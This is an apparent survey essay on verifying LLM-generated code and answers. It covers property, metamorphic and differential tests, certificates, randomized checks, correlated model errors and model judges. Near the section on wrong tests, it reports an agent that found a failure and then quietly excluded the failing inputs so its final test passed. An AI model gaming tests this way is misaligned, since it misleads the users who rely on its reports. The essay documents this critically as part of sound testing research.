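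One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. A mistake like that makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. On another problem, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them, which is somewhat reassuring, though only about five people saw each version of each problem.

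The experimenters also made sure that participants understood what each program was supposed to do, so the study is good evidence that concrete results help people recognise a program that does what they already want. It is weaker evidence that such results help people work out what they want, which is what the coffee seller needs to do.

In larger trials, a reference solution supplied the answers in place of a user, so they were always correct. On one collection of short Python problems, a single attempt by GPT-4-32k was right 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. Real users make mistakes and would gain less, but these results suggest that one well-chosen question brings most of the benefit.

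### Getting the model to ask

A user can't count on the model to ask about everything that is unclear. Fang and colleagues tested this by deleting details from complete programming problems, producing 419 problems with one to three gaps each. Six models could ask one question at a time, receive an answer, and write the program when they were ready. The models that wrote the best code were not necessarily good at asking. Extra reasoning made their code more correct but barely improved their ability to spot gaps, and they did much worse when a request had several gaps. Every gap in this test had a correct answer in the original problem, so a user who has never thought about the question is in a harder position.

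Software can make up for some of this by asking the user questions. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) describes a system called ClarifyGPT, which checks a request for ambiguity by testing whether programs generated from it behave consistently, and then asks the user targeted questions. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a tool that asks the programmer a series of yes-or-no design questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. The tool keeps the answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each one.

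Fourteen programmers added one feature to a conference website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, both running on the same model. Afterwards, they described the rules the code followed without looking at it. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. One participant, describing a feature built with Claude Code, admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

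Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, which is a reason to record each decision in plain words as well as in a test. The experiment measured whether people knew what their programs did, but a programmer can accurately describe a bad rule. The model also wrote the questions, so a matter that its questions missed and the programmer didn't think of would stay undecided.

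There is weaker evidence for asking people to examine a plan after the model has written it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error in the plan. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked a button to continue. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than people who considered failures or changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group.

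The paper's abstract presents the assumptions prompt as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, and the group given that prompt had the highest unadjusted accuracy. But in an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the odds that someone's feedback was accurate were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). Because these results conflict, such prompts can't be relied on to catch errors. This may be because participants could pick an assumption from a multiple-choice list written by GPT-4o, so they didn't have to work out what the task required.

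### Requirements written by a model

You can also ask a model to write the requirements. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested how well this works on ten real bugs from a widely used Java library. They described the correct behaviour for each bug in ordinary business language, then asked five models to turn each description into code that computes the expected result for any input, without showing them the program. They compared these results with those from a reference they had written by hand.

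Average agreement with the reference ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. All five models were perfect on a rule about time zones, and all struggled with one that chose a number type by counting digits. Most of the models were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may well do better. If errors were independent, a set of 20 expected results at 89% accuracy would have about a 10% chance of being entirely right. But the errors clustered in particular rules, so some sets would be faultless and others badly wrong.

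Careful people also misstate requirements. The hand-written reference agreed with the real program only 95.8% of the time, even though the researchers wrote it after studying the fix for each bug. Ma and Eisty found no clear link between how ambiguous a description was and how well the models did, but they could easily have missed one because they had only ten descriptions and took their ambiguity scores from a single LLM.

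Requirements written by an LLM are still a useful addition to a user's own list. Lahiri reports that such requirements caught one in eight bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that Daikon, the rule-inferring tool, had missed. But a program that satisfies them could have many other bugs.

### When the list itself is wrong

*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. This is sensible if the user treats the proposed checks as suggestions, because the model may write them to match its own answer. If it has divided all leavers by starting customers, its checklist will probably include "divides all leavers by starting customers", and the script will pass. Tests generated from existing code have the same weakness. Cunningham also suggests having an independent LLM check each item, which helps if the original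 model grades its own work too leniently, but not if the item itself is wrong. It is safer to generate the requirements in a fresh conversation, from the request alone, and for the user to read them before looking at the script.

A list of requirements can also be too weak without anyone noticing. Lahiri describes a formal specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

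Researchers can find such gaps before anyone has written the program. They take an input whose correct output they know and confirm that the specification accepts that output. Then they alter the output and count how often the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification accepts this result and rejects [2, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 3]. But it also accepts [2] and the empty list, so it catches only two of these four alterations. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects wrong ones, which reverses their meanings in the survey by Barr and colleagues.

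Anyone can do a rough version of this by looking for a useless answer that meets every requirement on the list. A script that returns 100% for any month when everybody leaves and 0% for every other month satisfies all three of the coffee seller's original requirements, but it fails the recorded test, which has an expected result of 5%.

A specification may be as wrong as the code. The owner might choose the 5% definition, record it as a test and get a script that passes, then learn that the bank's loan agreement counts newcomers who leave. The list, the test and the script would agree with one another but be wrong for the bank. Mathematicians face a similar problem when a formal statement doesn't match the informal claim. Lahiri argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. That is true when only the user's wishes matter, but here the bank's agreement determines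 which definition is correct. Showing the bank a worked example for one month before anyone writes the script would expose the mistake with little effort.

Many requirements are correct and easy to check but have little to do with what makes an output good. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that picks its own criteria, on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. SPADE produced nine checks, including one that searched for phrases such as "never order", and together they caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen, using criteria the researchers chose, caught 73% with four checks. Both sets falsely rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical conversations, SPADE added an unnecessary check for a neutral tone, but choosing the criteria by hand gave no advantage there, and each system caught only a third of the bad outputs.

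## Tests that work without knowing the right answer

Once a user has written down the requirements a correct output must meet, a computer can often check them on thousands of inputs. Property tests, metamorphic relations, differential tests and certificates can do this without an answer key. Each requires something different from the user, and a pass is much stronger evidence of correctness with some than with others.

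Suppose a delivery firm asks an LLM for a program that finds the shortest road distance between any two towns. The firm's map has thousands of towns, so nobody knows the right distances, but a map of four towns is enough to show how the tests work. The road between A and B is 1 kilometre long, the one between B and D is 10, the one between A and C is 2, and the one between C and D is 2. All the roads run both ways. A driver going from A to D can travel 11 kilometres through B or 4 kilometres through C, so the right answer is 4.

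Here is what a correct program and three faulty ones would report:

| Program | A to D | D to A | A to D with every road twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Always takes the nearest unvisited town | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| Counts roads instead of adding up their lengths | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports twice the true length | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The nearest-town program goes from A to B because B is only 1 kilometre away, and then has to take the 10-kilometre road to D. Starting from D, it goes to C first and so happens to find the best route.

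### Property tests

To write a property test, the user states a rule that every correct output obeys and writes a generator, a short piece of code that produces random valid inputs. A testing tool runs the program on each input and checks the rule. If an output breaks the rule, the tool looks for a smaller input whose output also breaks it, so the user has less to examine. Two well-known tools are QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default.

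Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where f is the program, X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is an input the program ought to handle, and P is the rule. X is usually too large to try in full, so the test checks a sample of it.

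For the delivery firm, the generator would draw random maps and pick two towns on each. The towns should have a route between them, since otherwise there is no distance to report. All three faulty programs obey two obvious rules: the distance from a town to itself is 0, and the distance between different towns is more than 0.

Naziri and colleagues show the same weakness with a program that sorts lists of numbers. If the only rule is that the output must be in order, a program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2 passes. The user also has to check that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Together, the two rules allow only one output for each list, so an output that obeys both must be right, but few tasks have such a complete set of rules.

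Good rules take some thought to find, but a few patterns recur. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that writes property tests for Python software, and gave it a list of patterns to look for. One is the round trip, where encoding something and then decoding it should return the original. Another is that some operations, such as removing duplicates, should change nothing when repeated. The agent found that a function meant to split a table of names and values into chunks kept returning the first chunk, so joining the chunks did not restore the table. It also found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative random numbers, which it should never do.

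When a property test fails, the user gets a specific input on which the program broke the rule. A pass means only that the tool found no such input among those it tried, and provides no evidence about faults the rule can't detect.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation specifies how the outputs for two related inputs should be related. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) dates metamorphic testing to 1998 and describes the procedure. The tester generates an input, transforms it into a second one, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if the outputs violate the relation. One relation can be used to check any number of generated inputs, possibly millions.

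Since every road on the firm's map runs both ways, the distance from A to D should equal the distance from D to A. The nearest-town program reports 11 one way and 4 the other, so it fails. The tester doesn't need to know that 4 is right to see that something is wrong. The program that counts roads passes this test, because it reports 2 both ways. But doubling the length of every road should double every distance, and this program still reports 2, so it fails that second test.

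Other tasks have similar relations. Sorting a table of sales differently should not change the total. A hotel search limited to four-star hotels should return only hotels that the unlimited search also returns. The relation sin(π − x) = sin(x) lets someone test a program that calculates sines to 100 digits without knowing the correct digits, as long as the test allows for rounding.

The program that reports twice the true length passes both tests, since it gives 8 in each direction and 16 on the enlarged map. Adding more relations of this kind won't help, because a test can't detect that every output has been multiplied by the same positive number if its verdict stays the same. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a version of this for optimisation models, which are sets of equations that a computer solves to find the cheapest or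 most profitable plan.

In their setting the fault is harmless, because doubling every plan's cost does not change which plan is cheapest. It would matter to a delivery firm that charges by the kilometre. To catch the fault, the firm has to compare the output with a length that did not come from the program. For example, if a 1-kilometre road joins A and B, the shortest distance between them can't be more than 1 kilometre, so the program is wrong if it reports 2.

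### Differential tests

In a differential test, the user gives the same inputs to two or more programs that should follow the same specification, then investigates every disagreement. When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong (*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, 2026), but the test does not show which.

The delivery firm could write, or ask for, a second program that lists every possible route and picks the shortest. On the small map it lists the routes of 11 and 4 kilometres and reports 4, which exposes all three faulty programs. It would be far too slow for the real map, since even 12 towns, all joined to one another, have almost ten million routes between any two of them. But the firm can compare the programs on small random maps, and many faults that occur on large maps also occur on small ones. The slow program is also short enough for someone to check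 by reading.

The software being tested may already contain a second way to compute the same result. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that an LLM wrote for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. One PostgreSQL function returns the value in a chosen row of a group, and another lists all the values in the group. The test used the first function to get the first value and compared it with the first item on the list. When the data included some tied rows, the list began with a value but the first function returned nothing.

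That test also discarded any request that PostgreSQL rejected, so it could not have revealed cases where PostgreSQL rejected a valid request. Similarly, if the delivery firm ignores every map on which its program crashes, the crashes won't count as failures.

Some disagreements are not faults. *CornerCase* (2026), which tests software that follows shared rules for network communication, reports that some disagreements arise because the set-up is incorrect or because the rules arguably allow more than one behaviour. If two routes tie for shortest, two correct programs may return different routes, so the firm should compare the routes' lengths instead.

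As with the coffee seller's scripts, two programs can agree because they share a mistake, such as giving a ferry crossing zero length. Programs from the same model are especially likely to share mistakes, and agreement between models is a weaker check than agreement between people who worked separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a case in which a program and a separately generated requirement for its output contained the same error.

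### Certificates

The tests so far can expose wrong answers but can seldom prove an answer correct. A certificate is extra output that lets a simple check provide that proof, as the two primes did for their product.

The firm could first ask its program to return the route as well as the distance, then add up the lengths of the roads on that route. This catches the program that doubles lengths, which returns the route through C and reports 8 kilometres when the two roads add up to 4. It does not catch the nearest-town program, which returns the route through B and correctly reports its length as 11 kilometres. A matching sum shows that a route of the reported length exists, so the shortest distance can't be more than that, but there may still be a shorter route.

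To show that, the program can return a number for each town as well. Suppose it returns 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D. The check is that no road is shorter than the difference between the numbers at its ends:

| Road | Length | Difference between its ends |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 10 | 3 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 |
| C–D | 2 | 2 |

Every road passes the check. The numbers rise from 0 at A to 4 at D, and by at most one per kilometre of road, so no route can be shorter than 4 kilometres. The route through C is exactly 4 kilometres, so 4 is the right answer. However the program found the answer, each road only has to be checked once, so the check is quick even on a map with thousands of towns. No numbers could certify 11, because they can rise by at most 4 along the route through C.

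If a certificate fails the check, the answer may still be right, but the user has no proof either way. For example, a program that returned 4 for the distance but 5 for town B would fail, because the road from A to B is only 1 kilometre long.

Many other problems have certificates. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, lists several, including certificates that prove a large number is prime or that an optimisation problem has no solution. For some kinds of optimisation, a powerful computer might find the best plan and a phone could verify it. A proposed solution to a differential equation, which describes how something changes, needs no separate certificate because anyone can check it by putting it into the equation, though the equation may have other solutions too.

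A certificate proves that the answer is right for the problem as stated. If the firm's map is missing a new bridge, 4 can be the certified shortest distance on the map and still be wrong on the ground. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes a more serious case from his work for Amazon's drone programme. He found collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

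### A random check that is almost a proof

Sometimes a few random trials can do nearly as well as a certificate. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this in the 1970s for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a program claims that P × Q = R, where all three matrices have n rows and n columns. Multiplying P by Q again in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check takes three steps:

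1. Choose a column v of n random zeros and ones.
2. Work out Q × v, and then multiply P by the result.
3. Compare this with R × v.

This takes no more than about 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that is three million instead of a billion.

For example, let P have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Q have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns R, which has 51 instead of 50. If v is (0, 1), then Q × v is (6, 8), and multiplying P by that gives (22, 50). R × v gives (22, 51), which exposes the mistake. If v is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses the mistake. Two of the four possible choices of v expose it.

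A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, however large the matrices are. If an entry of R is wrong, one number in v multiplies that entry's column. Switching that number between 0 and 1 while the rest of v stays fixed changes the difference between the two sides in the wrong entry's row, so the sides can match for at most one of the two choices. With a fresh v each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact or the comparison allows for rounding.

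This limit applies to every wrong product, so it holds whatever kinds of mistake the model tends to make. Few LLM outputs can be tested this well, but when one can, a user can be nearly certain of the result with very little work.

### What a run of passes shows

Without a guarantee like that, users often want to know how many passes are enough. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The earlier figure for the PDF files comes from this rule. 300 passes without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1% at 95% confidence, and 3,000 would limit it to 0.1%. With the 100 inputs that Hypothesis tries by default, the limit would be 3%.

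The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the delivery firm uses 300 random maps to test the program that counts roads, but the generator makes every road 1 kilometre long. The number of roads then equals the distance in kilometres, and the program passes every test. On the firm's real map, almost every answer is wrong. Property-testing generators often produce strange inputs on purpose to expose faults, so the rule may not apply to their results, even when those results are useful.

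The tests also have to be independent, because 300 small variations on one map provide much less evidence than 300 separate maps. If a test fails and the model repairs the program, the user needs to test it again on new inputs, because the model may have written the repair to fit the old ones.

The rule also covers only failures that the test can detect. A program that doubles every distance will pass the reversal test on three million maps. The user can then be confident that the program treats both directions alike, even though every distance it reports is wrong.

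### Detection rates on model-written work

Model-written tests can be very weak if the model also chooses the expected results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write 233,300 programs, half of them from deliberately flawed instructions, and identified the faulty ones by comparing them with reference solutions. They kept 6,066 faults that most tests missed. On average, the inputs in model-written tests triggered wrong behavior for 32% to 39% of these faults. But the tests reported only 1% to 2% of the faults, because their expected results were usually wrong too.

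One likely reason is that models tend to base expected results on the code they are shown, even when it is faulty. When the researchers hid the code and provided only the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case rose from 1% to 28.6%. The researchers had selected hard faults, so the rates for ordinary mistakes should be higher. The result still suggests that models are much better at finding inputs that expose a fault than at predicting the correct output, so it is a good reason to supply a property or relation that the output should satisfy instead of relying on the model's prediction.

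In *DUET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful way to predict expected results, which combined running model-written code with having a model reason through a plain outline of the program. With a 2024 model, the predictions were right 81.1% of the time on one collection of problems, so nearly one in five was still wrong. They also found that expected results taken from candidate programs give little help in choosing among those candidates, and are least reliable when most of the candidates are wrong.

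Differential tests have done better. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) measured how often a model's programs for the same task disagreed. Treating any disagreement as a sign of error detected more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs, and the detection rate rose with more programs and more test inputs. The amount of disagreement also puts a lower limit on the error rate. If two randomly chosen programs disagree on 30% of inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so the average error rate is at least 15%. Disagreement gives no upper limit, because programs that all make the same mistake don't disagree.

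There is less direct evidence on property tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a model write property tests and example tests for 16 faulty programs. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The property tests were better at finding slow programs and unexpected inputs, while the example tests were better at particular boundary values. The faulty programs were the standard solutions supplied with a well-known set of problems, rather than code written by a model. The researchers had also removed any test with a wrong property or expected result, so the figures apply only to tests that someone had already checked.

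Tanaka and colleagues also cite a study by He and co-workers, who used property tests to check model-written code and help the model improve it. This raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 23% to 37% compared with conventional test-driven methods. The improvement is evidence that property tests help while code is being written, but it doesn't measure how many faults remain in a program that passes them.

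Li and Hai give the most detailed figures for metamorphic relations. They planted 6,947 errors in 326 correct optimisation models and checked whether relations such as "more capacity never makes the best plan worse" still held. The tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error and raised no false alarms on the correct models. An earlier method, which raises an alarm whenever a large change to a number barely affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same correct models.

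Some of those tests consulted the correct structure of the problem, which someone checking a new output would not have. Without it, detection across all the planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and missing limits became impossible to detect:

| Planted error | Caught with the correct structure | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
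| A limit that points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| An item missing from the total | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| A missing limit | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| The whole total doubled | 0% | 0% |

The tests could not detect the missing limits because they had to find the limits in the model's own output. A user's own list of requirements could fill this gap.

Li and Hai also ran the tests on optimisation models that a small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, had written from word problems. The tests caught only 27.6% of the wrong models, and 62.7% of their alarms were for models with a wrong final value. When tests were skipped because their assumptions conflicted with how the model had used a number, the share of alarms that were for models with a wrong final value rose to 92.0%, but the share of wrong models caught fell to 15.9%. An alarm from either version is therefore worth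 investigating, but the lack of one is little reason to accept a model.

### When the test is wrong

In several studies, models wrote tests for established software written by people. These studies are only indirect evidence about model-written code, but they show how often a failed test is a false alarm. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from each of two test-writing systems. Nine (30%) were real faults for one system and four (13%) for the other. The samples were too small to show that one system was better.

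Screening removed most of the false alarms. An LLM discarded the likely ones, and the researchers then read and reproduced the remaining failures before reporting 180 of them to the software's maintainers. The maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3, and had not yet decided on the other 68. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or programs that hung. The rest were wrong results, which nobody would have noticed without a rule to compare them with.

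Maaz and colleagues found that 56% of 50 sampled reports from their agent described real faults. They had first excluded the fifth of reports that an LLM rated least convincing, so the share among all 984 reports was probably lower. It was also often unclear what counted as a fault. Before discussing the reports, the two researchers who judged them agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

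The agent tested the rule that Easter should fall on a Sunday and found a Python function that sometimes returned another day. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because those dates were in the older Julian calendar. In another case, the agent assumed from the name LookupDict that the code should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary (dict). The maintainer had already explained, in reply to an earlier complaint, that it was not meant to.

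A relation can also usually hold but fail in a few unusual cases. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model-written test for a program that reads YAML, a text format often used for settings. The test's relation was that extra spaces at the end of a file do not change its meaning. This is usually true, but in some blocks of text the spaces become part of the content, so correct software failed the test.

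Li and Hai's relations are mathematically proven, but their zero rate of false alarms "by design" holds only if the meaning of each number in a problem is identified correctly. An LLM did this in their trial, and it sometimes mistook a cost per item for an overall limit. The tests flagged 155 optimisation models whose final values were correct. In 76.8% of these cases the cause was a misread number, and in the other 23.2% the model was faulty but had reached the right value by accident.

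False alarms are also common outside code. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied relations to language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. About 60% of the 937 failures that people examined were real mistakes. Most of the others occurred because exact relations are hard to state for language, where a small change of wording can alter the meaning.

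*Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes useful questions to ask about a failed test. Do the code's comments state that it has this property, or did the tester assume it? Could the program receive this input in practice, or does something else screen it out first? If an LLM wrote the code, it probably also wrote the comments, which may contain the same misunderstanding. In that case, instead of the first question, it is better to ask whether the original request requires the property.

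Pasting a failed test back into the conversation without asking these questions can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Suppose the delivery firm's real map has one-way streets. The distance from A to D may differ from the distance from D to A, so the reversal test is wrong and a correct program will fail it. If the firm tells the model to make the test pass, the model may change the program to ignore the one-way signs.

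A model can also make a test pass by changing the test. Naziri and colleagues found an agent that discovered and reported a failure, but then excluded the inputs that caused it from its final test. Running only that test would have shown a pass. They recommend that test-writing systems record which inputs they exclude, and a user can ask a model for the same list before relying on its tests.

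## Using other models and repeated answers as checkers

A landlord asks an LLM how many days' notice she must give a tenant, and the model answers 30. She has no program to run or certificate to verify, but she can use models to check the answer in three ways. She can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answer is 30. She can show the answer to another model and ask whether it is right. Or she can ask that model to name something specific that might be wrong, and then check it.

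Suppose the notice period was 30 days for decades and the legislature raised it to 60 last spring. Most of the models' training text gives the old figure, so all 20 answers may be 30 days and the other model may label them correct. But if the other model's output mentions that the law may have changed recently, the landlord knows to check the current statute, which settles the matter.

### What agreement shows

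LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If the landlord asks in 20 fresh conversations and the answers split between 30 and 60, she knows some are wrong. If all 20 are the same, she knows the model answers consistently, but the answer could still be wrong.

Disagreement between answers is still a good warning of error, as it was in the differential tests of model-written programs. But it can't reveal stable mistakes, which a model makes every time you repeat the request.

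Taking a majority vote helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 21% and 2%. Someone with equal numbers of both kinds of question gains nothing overall from voting, but as they take more samples, they see larger majorities for wrong answers as well as right ones.

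### Errors that every checker misses

One remedy is to ask different models. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and they miss them independently, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all three.

Now suppose that one error in ten is invisible to all three checkers. Of 1,000 errors, each checker misses those 100 and another 100 of the 900 visible ones, so its miss rate is still 20%. But about 101 errors, or 10%, are now missed by all three: the 100 invisible ones and about one visible one. Adding seven more checkers like these would still leave 100 errors undetected. Testing each checker separately would give the same 20% in both cases, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to give all the checkers the same known errors and count how many they all miss.

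The first strong evidence on using agreement as a check came from software written by people. In the 1980s, some engineers wanted to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result, a method called N-version programming. Some also proposed testing critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assuming the output was right whenever the versions agreed. Both ideas depend on separately written programs failing independently.

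Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

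Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the programs' limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from one another.

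*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such overlaps partly to shared readings of an ambiguous specification. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier trial and thought that none of the common faults came from it. They also warned that their experiment used a single, fairly small program, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile even if it is less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

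In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Unlike the original researchers, they traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

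Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million tests. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, but the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program.

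### How often language models share mistakes

Different language models also give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

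Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. A second opinion from another company's model therefore only slightly reduces the risk that both models make the same mistake.

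*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on Colombian law. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without an answer key can't tell which one. The user also can't tell which model is best overall, so the vote may still beat a model they would have chosen by reputation.

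Forecasts can be averaged instead of put to a vote, but this runs into the same difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's variance, is

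(1 + 2r) / 3

With r = 0, averaging removes two-thirds of the variance, but with r = 0.77 it removes only about 15%. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would mean a reduction of roughly half, though that range comes from other research on different questions.

Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from pairs of models to a set of hard science questions. In the four pairs it illustrates, when at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time. A low figure can partly reflect how rarely both models are wrong at once, but a range this wide is a good reason to test several pairs on questions with known answers before relying on one.

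### A verdict on the whole answer

A model that judges other models' answers tends to accept the mistakes it would have made. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others. Each judge overmarked less accurate models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also undermarked more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. The overmarking was worst for models from the judge's own company.

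A judge that reads the reasoning in a proof might do better than one that only compares final answers. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested this by asking models to prove lemmas from new research papers and to judge the proofs. Lemmas are smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. In the first round, in September 2025, each model judged its own proofs, and mathematicians then reviewed 44 that the models had accepted.

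The mathematicians upheld 83% of the proofs that GPT-5 accepted, 80% of those that DeepSeek-R1 accepted and 67% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. They reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

Between one in six and one in three of the accepted proofs was wrong, so a model judge's acceptance is a weak basis for trusting a proof that other work will depend on. Peyronnet and colleagues treat these results as evidence that model judges are reliable, which may be fair for ranking models. The error rate among accepted proofs is high partly because so few of the proofs were right to begin with, which makes any acceptance weaker evidence. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its own proofs of about 240 lemmas, or roughly 30. At the error rate the mathematicians found, about 5 of those would be wrong. If nearly all the proofs it rejected were also wrong,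 it accepted only about 2% of the wrong proofs.

Judges also disagree widely about the same proofs. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro attempted 358 lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 104 of its proofs and GPT-5 accepted 12, so they disagreed about at least 92 proofs, and one of them was wrong about each. Peyronnet and colleagues sensibly relied on the strictest judge. But mathematicians had not yet graded the proofs from this round or the next, so nobody had established that the strictest judge was also the most accurate.

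Requiring many judgements to agree has worked better on competition problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The system generated hundreds of candidate proofs for each problem and accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions of the same model. It kept revising its best candidates until one passed or it ran out of rounds.

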